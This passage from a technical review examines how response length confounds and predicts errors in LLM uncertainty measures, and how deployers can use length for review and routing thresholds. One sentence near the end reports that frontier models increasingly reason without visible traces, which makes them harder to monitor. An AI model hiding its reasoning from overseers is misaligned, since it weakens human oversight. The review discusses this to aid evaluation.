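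*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also reports a small, reassuring check, in which its model judge was 92% accurate on facts from short answers and 94% accurate on facts from long ones. But similar accuracy does not rule out a length bias, because a judge could be too strict with short answers and too lenient with long ones. High accuracy does not rule it out either, since the grader in the example labels 90 of the 100 answers correctly and still raises the AUROC of length to 0.60. A better check would compare the judge's labels with human labels and count, for short and long answers separately, how many right answers the judge rejected and how many wrong ones it accepted.

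Outputs can also be too long for a judge to grade. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that a prompt containing the output, the references and the grading instructions can exceed the judge's context window. Counting those outputs as wrong would create the same leak as Althoubi's unmatched responses, and dropping them would remove the longest outputs from the test.

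Averaging over several judges reduces the variation that comes from relying on a single judge, but it cannot remove a length bias that all the judges share. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that the choice of a single judge could move an AUROC by about 0.08 in either direction, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging over four judges with different models and prompts roughly halved this variation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

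## Testing uncertainty measures after removing length

A program that only compares option letters or numbers scores short and long answers the same way, which removes one reason why length and measured error are correlated. Harder questions can still produce a correlation because they often lead to both longer text and more mistakes. To test whether an uncertainty measure detects anything beyond length, researchers use a length control, which removes what length alone predicts. They can subtract the length trend from each score, compare only responses of similar length, or check whether the score improves a prediction that already uses length. Each method can also remove real evidence of doubt, and how much it removes depends on why the long responses are long.

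### Subtracting the length trend

UNCERTAINTY-LINE, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, begins by fitting a straight line to the uncertainty scores u of many responses and their lengths T:

û = αT + β

The corrected score is the part that the line does not predict, which statisticians call the residual:

u′ = u − û

Suppose one response has a score of 6 and 40 tokens, another has a score of 5 and 20 tokens, and the fitted line is 0.1 × length + 1. The line predicts 5 for the longer response and 3 for the shorter one, so the residuals are 1 and 2. After the correction, the shorter response looks more uncertain, even though its original score was lower. Fitting the line doesn't require knowing which responses are right. Althoubi applied the same idea to hedge counts, using ranks instead of raw values.

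On some tasks quality itself changes with length, and then part of the trend is worth keeping. For these, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, q̂ = δT + γ, to the quality scores of graded responses, and subtract it too:

u′ = u − û − q̂

If quality falls with length, δ is negative, and subtracting q̂ raises the uncertainty of long responses. In the example, suppose quality falls by 0.06 per token. Ignoring a constant shared by both responses, the second step adds 2.4 to the uncertainty of the longer response and 1.2 to that of the shorter one. The results are 3.4 and 3.2, so the original order returns. It would not return if quality fell by less than 0.05 per token. The outcome depends on the scales of the uncertainty and quality scores because the formula has no factor for converting between their units.

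Subtracting a fitted line removes only the average trend with length. If the surprisals of individual tokens vary independently, the spread of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so sums at 80 tokens are twice as spread out as sums at 20. After the correction, long responses will therefore tend to rank as both the most and the least certain. The spread of mean surprisal instead shrinks with length, so short responses tend to fill both ends of that ranking. A user who flags the top tenth of corrected sums may still flag mostly long responses, even though the corrected scores have no overall correlation with length.

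### Results on translation, summaries and arithmetic

Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. All three translated eight sets of texts into English, and two of them also wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (the XSum dataset) and solved GSM8K problems.

In translation, sums and averages showed opposite trends in all three models, not only in Llama 3.1 8B. Summed surprisal rose with length in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, with slopes from 0.203 to 0.631. Mean surprisal fell in all 24, with slopes from −0.004 to −0.175. Predictive entropy also fell in all 24, with slopes from −0.057 to −0.236. The slopes are comparable because lengths and scores were rescaled.

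The corrected scores were evaluated with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on discarding responses one by one, the most uncertain first, and tracking the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 0 if the order is no better than random and 1 if it is the best possible order. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after the correction. The translation figures are averages over the eight datasets, with quality scores from COMET, a model that grades translations.

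| Score | Slope, translation | Ratio, translation | Slope, GSM8K | Ratio, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal | 0.45 | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
| Mean surprisal | −0.06 | 0.41 → 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.30 → 0.38 |
| Predictive entropy | −0.11 | 0.44 → 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Difference in wording among samples | 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.36 |

The translation results are good evidence that length was mostly noise in that task, which makes sense because the length of a translation depends mainly on the length of the original sentence. Vashurin and colleagues added no quality trend back, so the gains can only come from removing length. The largest gain for Llama was on Finnish, where the ratio for summed surprisal rose from 0.19 to 0.47.

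The method assumes that translation quality does not depend on length, which is only roughly true. Vashurin and colleagues describe most of the quality trends as statistically insignificant, but in their own results 45 of the 72 slopes differ from zero at the usual 5% level. Most of these slopes are small, and their direction can depend on the grader. For translations from Lithuanian by EuroLLM, one of the three models, the slope is −0.027 with COMET and 0.156 with XCOMET, another grading model.

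The GSM8K gains need a different interpretation because they come from the version of the correction that adds the quality trend back. Vashurin and colleagues used that version because longer solutions were less often right (a slope of −0.277 for Llama). Before the correction, mean surprisal was slightly lower for long solutions than for short ones, indicating more certainty. Afterwards the score indicated less certainty for long solutions, with a trend comparable to that of accuracy. The ratio for mean surprisal rose from 0.30 to 0.38, probably in part because the correction added length information that the score had lacked. Summed surprisal, which already rose with length, gained only 0.01. The corrected score is better for catching errors, but the gain does not show that the original score contained hidden information about uncertainty.

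On the summaries, quality rose slightly with length, and the correction changed the ratios of the three token-level scores by at most 0.03.

The relationship between length and uncertainty may also not be linear. When Vashurin and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to Llama's translations, predictive entropy did worse than with a straight line on all eight datasets, with translation quality measured by COMET. With a cubic curve, it did about as well as with the line. This is puzzling, since a quadratic can match any straight line and a cubic can match both. At the least, a closer fit to length does not guarantee a better uncertainty measure. Vashurin and colleagues also warn that a line may not be enough for multi-step reasoning, and reasoning traces vary in length far more than translations do.

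### Comparing responses of similar length

Sorting responses into groups of similar length requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. Braun and colleagues formed their ten groups separately for each model, benchmark and run. They left out truncated responses, so the token limit cannot explain the link between length and error.

The table shows the change in AUROC averaged over the three models and four benchmarks, followed by each model's values before and after controlling for length. Maximum entropy is the entropy at the most uncertain position. U-Lens, the score that Braun and colleagues propose, multiplies predictive entropy by cone alignment.

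| Score | Average change | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | −0.162 | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.678 → 0.523 |
| TokUR | −0.094 | 0.751 → 0.651 | 0.683 → 0.613 | 0.655 → 0.542 |
| Maximum entropy | −0.050 | 0.642 → 0.588 | 0.718 → 0.679 | 0.671 → 0.612 |
| Self-Certainty | −0.044 | 0.678 → 0.561 | 0.722 → 0.691 | 0.608 → 0.624 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.018 | 0.683 → 0.658 | 0.694 → 0.686 | 0.658 → 0.635 |
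| Predictive entropy | −0.015 | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 |
| U-Lens | −0.018 | 0.732 → 0.684 | 0.743 → 0.710 | 0.657 → 0.683 |

The formulas explain some of the drops. TokUR grows with trace length, as it did with padding. Maximum entropy also grows, because a longer trace has more positions where the distribution might be unusually spread out. Semantic entropy lost little, partly because Braun and colleagues computed it from the final answers of ten samples and ignored the traces. It can still be related to trace length, since a hard question can produce both long traces and disagreement among the answers.

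Predictive entropy's average change combines losses of 0.022 on Gemma 4 and 0.039 on Qwen3.5 with a gain of 0.018 on Magistral 1.1. A gain is possible because dilution can lower the average entropy of long traces even though they are more often wrong. Comparing traces of similar length removes this problem. On Magistral 1.1, token count beat predictive entropy by 0.070 before the control, but predictive entropy still contained information that length did not.

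Self-Certainty varied even more, losing 0.117 on Gemma 4 and gaining 0.016 on Magistral 1.1. How much a score depends on length therefore varies between models even when the formula is the same, so a control run on one model is weak evidence about another.

Some of the length effect remains within the groups, as it did on RAGTruth. If the error rate rises steadily from the shortest response to the longest, splitting the responses into k equal groups reduces length's advantage over guessing to roughly 1/k of its original size. With ten groups, an AUROC of 0.686 should fall to about 0.519, close to the 0.524 that Braun and colleagues found. A measure that only tracked length would still score slightly above 0.5, so the fair benchmark for a controlled score is the controlled score of token count.

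More groups would remove more of the length effect but make the results noisier. Gemma 4 answered 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which leaves about 11 errors per group of 100, and presumably fewer among the shortest responses. In a group with a single error, the AUROC depends entirely on where that one response ranks. Braun and colleagues weight groups by their number of responses, so such a group counts as much as a group of the same size with 30 errors. Averaging over benchmarks and three runs reduces the noise, but small differences between scores after controlling for length are still weak evidence that one measure is better than another.

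### Matching lengths before the test

Researchers can also match the lengths of right and wrong answers when choosing the test set. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, did this for systems that look up passages and have a model answer from them. They had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions from two datasets. Then they prompted the model to make one unsupported change to an answer, such as a different name, date or number, and kept the edited answer if a model judged that the passages did not support it. They selected sound and altered answers from the same word-count groups.

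After this matching, length had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530 across the eight combinations of model and dataset, while perplexity had 0.81 to 0.91. Length therefore cannot account for perplexity's success on these answers. Ansari and Agrahari report no score for length before matching, so it is unknown how much length would have contributed without it.

The test was also easy for perplexity. When the passage gives the right date, the model is bound to assign a low probability to a false one inserted into the answer. On 875 answers from RAGTruth, which other models had written without any such prompt, the average AUROC of perplexity was only 0.584. Ansari and Agrahari then gave the models just one passage per question and labeled the unsupported answers that arose naturally. In two combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC of perplexity dropped to 0.285 and 0.200, so unsupported answers usually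 looked *more* certain than supported ones. The model had probably filled the gap with information learned in training, in words to which it assigned a high probability. With two passages per question, the AUROC recovered to about 0.75 in both cases. These samples contain only 100 answers each, and in one of them just 7 were supported. Still, the reversal shows that a measure's result on a length-matched test can differ greatly from its performance in use.

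Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also built a test set of this kind, in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* According to Braun and colleagues, the benchmark is length-neutral because Heo, Xiong and colleagues found systematic differences in length between the right and wrong responses that models wrote naturally. No uncertainty measure can score well on such a benchmark by tracking length, so no later correction is necessary, but the responses no longer have the mix of lengths a user would see.

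### Adding a score to a prediction from length

A user who can see the text already knows its length, so the relevant comparison is between length alone and length combined with an uncertainty score. The benefit of adding the score depends on how much it overlaps with length. Suppose length has an AUROC of 0.66 and the score has an AUROC of 0.62. If the score is only a noisy copy of length, combining them still gives 0.66. If the score is independent of length, and both follow bell curves, the combination reaches about 0.70.

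Li and colleagues measured this benefit for UMAS, their method for systems in which several copies of a model discuss a question. UMAS takes the summed log-probability of each response in the discussion, adjusts it for the confidence of the other copies' responses, and averages the results. They tested UMAS in the same 20 settings as the standard measures, with 200 questions in each.

One control for length computes the AUROC within four groups of responses of similar length. The other fits a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to predict correctness from length. It then measures how much adding the uncertainty score to the regression raises the AUROC. The table gives averages over the 20 settings and the number of settings in which this gain was statistically significant.

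| Score | AUROC | Within length groups | Gain over length | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.663 | 0.560 | | |
| Summed surprisal | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.018 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.019 | 5 |
| Entropy over sampled outputs | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.041 | 12 |
| UMAS without the adjustment | 0.709 | 0.669 | 0.044 | 11 |
| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 14 |

Token count beat all three standard measures before the control for length, but fell below all of them within the length groups. It kept more of its advantage than in the experiments by Braun and colleagues, as expected with four groups instead of ten.

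These results also bear on whether to divide surprisal by length. Without a control for length, summed surprisal led perplexity by 0.061. Within groups of similar length, it led by 0.005, and the two measures added almost exactly the same amount to a prediction based on length. Most of the sum's lead in these systems therefore came from its built-in dependence on length. This may not hold for single models that answer in a sentence or less, where Aichberger and colleagues found their largest differences.

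UMAS measures more than length. Its lead over the strongest standard measure shrank from 0.120 to 0.082 within length groups. When Li and colleagues added UMAS to a regression that already contained summed surprisal, the length of the final response and the length of the whole discussion, the AUROC rose by 0.041, with a significant gain in 14 of the 20 settings.

The gains in the table should not be added to the 0.663 for token count, because that would put length and UMAS together at 0.719, below UMAS alone. The regression must have started from a higher baseline, perhaps because for UMAS it used the length of the whole discussion, which may predict errors better than the length of the final response.

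Subtracting the length trend from a score is closely related to combining the score with length. In a linear regression on both, the weight on the score depends only on the part of the score that length does not predict, which is the residual in UNCERTAINTY-LINE. The combined prediction also uses length to rank responses, whereas the residual alone does not, so a low AUROC for the residual is no reason to ignore length.

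### When removing length removes evidence

The main objection to all these controls is that length may result from the uncertainty researchers want to measure. If 10 of 100 short responses and 50 of 100 long ones are wrong, a score that has one high value for every long response and one low value for every short one has an AUROC of 0.74 across all 200 responses. Its AUROC within each length group is 0.5 because the score is constant there.

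These figures have two possible explanations. The model may be unsure about some questions and write longer responses to them because it checks its work and starts again. The score then detects that uncertainty perfectly, but controlling for length makes it look useless. Alternatively, some questions may need more steps, which make the responses longer and add chances for error, although the model is equally sure throughout. The score then detects only the number of steps, and controlling for length correctly reduces it to 0.5. The counts are identical in both cases, so no analysis of these 200 responses alone can distinguish them.

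The same ambiguity affects the results of Braun and colleagues. TokUR scored higher than predictive entropy before they controlled for length (0.696 against 0.673) and lower afterwards (0.602 against 0.658).

| Why long traces contain more errors | What TokUR's drop means | Better detector of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt makes the model write more | The control hid part of the doubt that TokUR had detected | TokUR, at 0.696 |
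| The task requires more text and causes more errors | TokUR had been separating long tasks from short ones | Predictive entropy, at 0.658 |

If doubt causes length, responses of nearly equal length reflect nearly equal amounts of doubt. Token count's AUROC of 0.524 after controlling for length is therefore not evidence against it as an uncertainty measure either.

Grader error is another explanation. Santilli and colleagues showed that some graders reject correct answers because they are long. In that case, removing the effect of length is right because it removes a measurement error. The version of UNCERTAINTY-LINE that adds a quality trend back would do harm here, because it learns the trend from the grader's scores and so would also penalize long answers. This danger is real, since COMET and XCOMET scores have opposite slopes against length on the same translations.

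Adding the quality trend back also leaves open why length is related to quality. It restores the whole relationship, whether it comes from doubt, the task or the grader. This is enough for predicting errors but not for determining what an uncertainty measure detects.

Comparing responses of equal length can create a misleading pattern. Suppose a trace is long either because the problem needs many steps or because doubt led to extra checking. Among traces of 8,000 tokens, those with the most doubt will then tend to be on problems that needed fewer steps. If extra steps cause errors, these problems are easier, which offsets some of the errors that doubt causes. A good measure of doubt would then look worse within the group than it really is. Because of this problem, known as collider bias, the controlled AUROC is not always a safe lower limit.

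Evidence from outside these tests can help choose between the explanations. In translation, the source sentence largely determines the length of the output, so removing the effect of length is reasonable, and the gains from UNCERTAINTY-LINE support this. For reasoning traces, the evidence suggests a mixture. Yi and colleagues and Wang both found that wrong traces were longer than right ones even among attempts at the same problem, though Wang found a much larger gap across different problems. The full drop in AUROC under length control therefore probably overstates how much of a measure's success came from the task, at least for models like these.

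Another option is to hold the question fixed instead of the length. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a tool that estimates whether a response is correct without access to the model's probabilities, and tests it this way. The test uses 397 questions that several models answered, with at least one right and one wrong response to each. Responses to the same question share its difficulty, so the tool cannot succeed by recognizing hard questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.726 within questions, compared with 0.742 for all 2,389 responses together.

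This control suits cases where the task causes both length and error, and it preserves any difference in length that doubt causes between attempts. However, the responses to each question come from different models, so a tool could do well partly by detecting the style of the better models. Sampling one model repeatedly would avoid that, but the comparison would still exclude questions on which every attempt fails and miss any doubt that all the attempts share.

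## Using length to decide when to trust, defer or retry

Someone who has to act on a model's answer can use length without knowing why it predicts errors. Length-controlled scores help researchers find out what a measure detects, but a deployer who discarded length would only lose a useful clue. The deployer needs to know whether a rule such as "have a person check the longest responses" prevents enough errors to justify the checking. AUROC can't show this, because it summarizes the ranking over all thresholds and doesn't account for the harm errors do or the effort checks take.

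Length appeals to deployers mainly because it is nearly free. It requires no extra calls to the model, no change to the prompt and no access to token probabilities, so Devic and colleagues propose it as a standard baseline for reasoning models. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, show how much this can matter when a small model passes some questions to a large one. Suppose the small model answers every question k times, a rule then passes on a share r of the questions, and a response from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model. The cost per question is k + rγ, compared with γ for always using the large model, so routing saves money only if

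γ > k / (1 − r)

The paper's own signal was a form of semantic entropy that needs ten samples per question from the small model. With that signal, deferring saves money only if a large-model response costs more than 11.1 times as much as a small-model response when 10% of questions go to the large model, or more than 14.3 times as much when 30% do. On GSM8K the signal detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but the large model was only about 12 times the size of the small one. If cost follows size, deferring 30% of questions would cost more than sending them all to the large model. A length rule needs only one response per question, which lowers the thresholds to 1.1 and 1.4.

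### A threshold from logged responses

Suppose a company has 1,000 logged responses by one model to one kind of question, and people have marked each one right or wrong. A review costs $2 and corrects 90% of the errors it covers. An error that reaches a customer costs $10, so reviewing a wrong response saves $9 on average. Review pays wherever the error rate is above 2/9, or about 22%. The company sorts the responses by length:

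| Length percentile | Responses | Errors | Error rate | Net gain from reviewing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 500 | 15 | 3% | −$865 |
| 50 to 80 | 300 | 25 | 8% | −$375 |
| 80 to 90 | 100 | 20 | 20% | −$20 |
| 90 to 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% | $160 |

The company should review only the longest tenth of responses. If it had only compared error rates above and below the 80th percentile of length, it would have found 30% and 5% and concluded that the whole longest fifth was worth reviewing. Reviewing that fifth would gain $140 instead of $160, because reviewing the responses between the 80th and 90th percentiles costs $20 more than it saves.

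Length has an AUROC of about 0.78 in this example, regardless of what an error costs. If an error cost $4, review would pay only above an error rate of 56%, so the company should review nothing. If an error cost $100, the company should review everything, since even the shorter half has an error rate above the break-even point of 2.2%.

The error rates are also uncertain. With 20 errors in 100 responses, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%, so the third band might still be worth reviewing. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a cautious way to choose a threshold for any uncertainty score. The method estimates the error rate among the responses a threshold would let through, computes an upper confidence bound on that rate, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the user's target.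 In the example, the 900 shorter responses contain 60 errors, a rate of 6.7%, but a 95% upper bound is about 8%. A company that could tolerate at most 7% should therefore not rely on this threshold. Any such guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the logged ones.

The company should also check whether it could make the same decisions before the model writes anything. On a synthetic arithmetic test, Pishehvar and colleagues found that multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations predicted the small model's errors about as well as semantic entropy did. In *HalluCXR*, the type of request predicted errors almost as well as response length for some of the models that wrote about chest X-rays. If such a rule works, the company can send risky questions elsewhere immediately and avoid paying for the first response.

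### What makes a threshold fail

A length threshold chosen on one task may not suit another. Althoubi calls length the least portable signal he measured. Its AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500 for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. The AUROC of agreement among samples also fell, by up to 0.167, though it rose slightly for one model. Log-probability had a higher AUROC on the other benchmarks for six of the eight models.

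Part of the loss probably comes from pooling benchmarks with different typical lengths. Qwen3 8B with reasoning averaged 10,376 tokens on AMC, a set of competition problems, and was right 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro it averaged 4,896 tokens and was right 83% of the time. A single threshold for both would flag AMC responses more often, even though they are wrong less often. This is a good reason to compute length percentiles separately for each task.

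Changing the model can also make a length threshold unsuitable. On MMLU-Pro, Olmo 3 7B wrote 8,111 tokens on average and Qwen3 32B wrote 3,186, so a threshold chosen for Olmo would flag few of Qwen's responses. Length also depends on the model's settings. The two Qwen3 models wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens with reasoning on as with it off.

Althoubi also trained his six-signal combination on one model family, Gemma 3, and applied it to another, Olmo 3. Its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.870 for a combination trained on Olmo itself, but its calibration error was 0.343 instead of 0.097. It ranked the responses almost as well, but its scores were much less well calibrated, so a fixed threshold chosen on one family may not suit another.

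Even the same model can write much less about the same problem when the context changes. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models each problem by itself, after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays, and as the second question in a conversation about unrelated problems. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Problem alone | After irrelevant text | Second question |
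|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 (78.3%) | 3,711 (57.6%) | 4,476 (72.5%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11,121 (81.6%) | 7,619 (78.0%) | 4,669 (73.2%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,638 (84.1%) | 2,047 (82.6%) | 1,353 (78.5%) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 12,364 (85.1%) | 6,939 (82.1%) | 4,722 (83.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12,927 (89.6%) | 10,922 (89.6%) | 3,334 (88.7%) |

With gpt-oss-120b, the irrelevant text shortened the average trace by about two thirds while the error rate nearly doubled. A length threshold chosen on isolated problems would fail dangerously here, flagging fewer responses even though more were wrong.

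The missing text was mostly checking. In Qwen3 32B's traces on MATH-500, the irrelevant passage shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. Rodionov and colleagues did not test whether longer traces were still wrong more often within each condition. If longer traces were, recomputing the percentiles for each kind of context would fix the threshold.

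An instruction to be brief, such as Hakim's word limit, can also push most responses below an old threshold. If the trace is hidden, there is no length to measure unless the provider reports a count of reasoning tokens or shows a summary. In *SELFDOUBT*'s tests, the length of such summaries was still informative, but a provider could change how it writes them at any time. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which could make length less informative even when the trace is visible.

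A deployer can catch some of these changes by tracking the share of responses above the threshold. If it was 10% when the deployer set the threshold and is now 3%, something has changed. A stable share doesn't rule out a change, because the error rates above and below the threshold may still have moved. The deployer therefore also needs to keep checking a random sample of short responses, since reviewing only long ones wouldn't show whether the short ones had got worse.

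### Adding stated confidence

Devic and colleagues got better results from trace length when they combined it with verbalized confidence. They put both on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then added them with signs chosen so that a higher total means more uncertainty:

u = (length − average length) / SD of length − (confidence − average confidence) / SD of confidence

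Suppose a model's traces average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A 6,000-token trace with 80% stated confidence scores 1 + 1 = 2. A 3,000-token trace with 95% stated confidence scores −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

For the four larger reasoning models, the sum of the length and stated-confidence signals had a higher AUROC than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The two signals were only loosely correlated, and length still helped to predict whether an answer was right among answers with the same stated confidence.

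One likely reason is that models tend to state a few round numbers, such as 90 or 95, which leaves many answers tied. Suppose stated confidence ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 50% of right-wrong pairs and ties them in another 40%. Its AUROC is 0.70, since each tie counts as half. If length orders 65% of the tied pairs correctly, using it only to break ties raises the AUROC to 0.76.

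The sum requires no labeled answers, but it requires a batch of earlier responses to calculate the averages and standard deviations. Those responses have to come from the same model and task, for the same reasons that a threshold does. The combination also requires changing the prompt to ask for confidence, which isn't necessary when using length alone.

More elaborate combinations may not be worth the extra effort. Across five benchmarks, including the one used for training, Althoubi's six-signal combination beat plain agreement among samples by an average of 0.012. On the other four alone, it did worse by 0.0003. Althoubi used a stronger baseline than Devic and colleagues did, since agreement takes several responses to measure. Devic and colleagues' sum also has no trained weights that could fail on a new task.

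### Passing verbose answers to a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues used a cascade in which a weaker model answers first. If its answer has more than three tokens, a stronger model answers instead.

On Qasper, the questions about research papers, 63.81% of Mistral 7B's answers were verbose, as were 31.79% of GPT-4o's. With the cascade from Mistral to GPT-4o, the figure was 16.60%. (The abstract gives 16.16%, which is the average over all five datasets.)

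Almost any pair of models would show a large drop like this one under this rule, whether or not the answers improved, because a verbose answer remains only if both models write one. If the two models were verbose independently of each other, that would happen on 0.638 × 0.318, or about 20%, of the questions.

The results for answer quality are more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that the cascade had a higher F1 score than choosing between the two models at random at the same average cost, on all five datasets and with all three pairs of models. It also beat a perplexity-based rule with Mistral and GPT-4o, the only pair on which they tested one. The cascade from Gemma 2 9B to Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than using Gemini for everything.

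However, F1 penalizes extra words, so replacing a long correct answer with a short correct one raises the score without improving accuracy. Some of the gain probably does reflect better accuracy, since verbose answers also had lower recall. Grading the cascade by recall or with a model judge would show how much.

With Mistral on Qasper, the cascade would cost about two thirds as much as using GPT-4o throughout, because it sends nearly two thirds of the questions to GPT-4o. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-4o cost about 29 times as much per input token as Mistral, and nearly all the tokens are input, so running Mistral first adds little to the cost. A second version of the rule lets the user set a budget by sending GPT-4o only some of the questions that Mistral answered verbosely.

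A cascade helps only when the stronger model correctly answers questions that the smaller one gets wrong, so a good error detector is not enough. Pishehvar and colleagues note that both models tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on very hard ones, so escalation helps mostly on questions of intermediate difficulty. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution had an AUROC of only 0.522 for identifying questions that the small model got wrong and the large one got right. A length rule that mainly tracks difficulty could have the same weakness and escalate questions that neither model can answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, both models lacked the necessary knowledge, and Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that escalation was the wrong remedy.

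Deployers can check for this by running the stronger model on a sample of flagged questions from their logs. They can then count the wrong answers it corrects and subtract the correct answers it replaces with wrong ones.

### Choosing among several attempts

Length can also help choose between several responses to the same question. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times. They compared the response with the shortest trace, a random one and the one with the longest trace, excluding traces that reached the token limit. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

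| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest trace scored higher than the longest in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, including those with GPQA-Diamond, and higher than a random trace in 12 of them. It fell furthest behind a random trace with QwQ on one of the competitions, where the gap was 5.6 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The evidence is stronger for avoiding the longest trace than for always choosing the shortest.

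Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method that starts several responses in parallel, stops them all once the first few have finished reasoning, and takes a majority vote among those few. With three finished responses, the method generally beat a vote among all the responses for the same number of tokens, and it took up to 33% less time. With only the fastest response, it did better than voting when the budget was small, but for three of the four models, ordinary voting overtook it as the number of samples grew.

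This use of length compares responses to the same question, so it needs no threshold. A threshold applied across questions would often misjudge these models' answers. On the competition problems, Llama Nemotron's wrong answers to easy questions averaged 11,100 tokens, while its right answers to hard ones averaged 12,400. Sorting by length would tend to mark those right answers as less certain. Even among questions of similar difficulty, wrong answers aren't always longer. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, right answers were about as long as wrong ones or slightly longer for all four models.

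Althoubi took a vote among each model's eight attempts at a problem, weighting the votes by a confidence signal. He tested six signals, including length, and a trained combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, weighting did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 cases, 40 of which used length alone.

Weighted and plain voting picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases. If six of eight responses agree, for example, the other two can win only if their weights are more than three times as large on average. When the two methods differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the other 43.7% of those cases, weighting would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

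The result shows that weighting votes is a poor way to use these signals, even when they have a high AUROC. It does not test the method of Hassid and colleagues, which removes the slower responses from the vote and can save tokens even when the answer stays the same.

### How people respond to longer explanations

Without such a rule, users tend to trust longer answers more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people in the United States estimated the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o was right. The researchers varied how sure each explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions had about 9 words and gave no reasons, for example "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

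People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the topics in the multiple-choice questions, so experts might do better.

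The researchers set the response length, so it carried no information about whether an answer was right. In many of the settings where models choose their own length, longer responses are more often wrong. A reader who trusts longer responses more in those settings would do better to trust them less.

The wording of an answer helped people more than its length did. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that writes "I am not sure" when the model's own probability for its answer is low and "I am sure" when it is high. With this wording, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they became better at spotting wrong answers. It did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves, probably because knowing that an answer was doubtful did not tell them which other option was right. A deployer could choose the wording from a length-based score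 instead of the model's probability, but the study did not test that.
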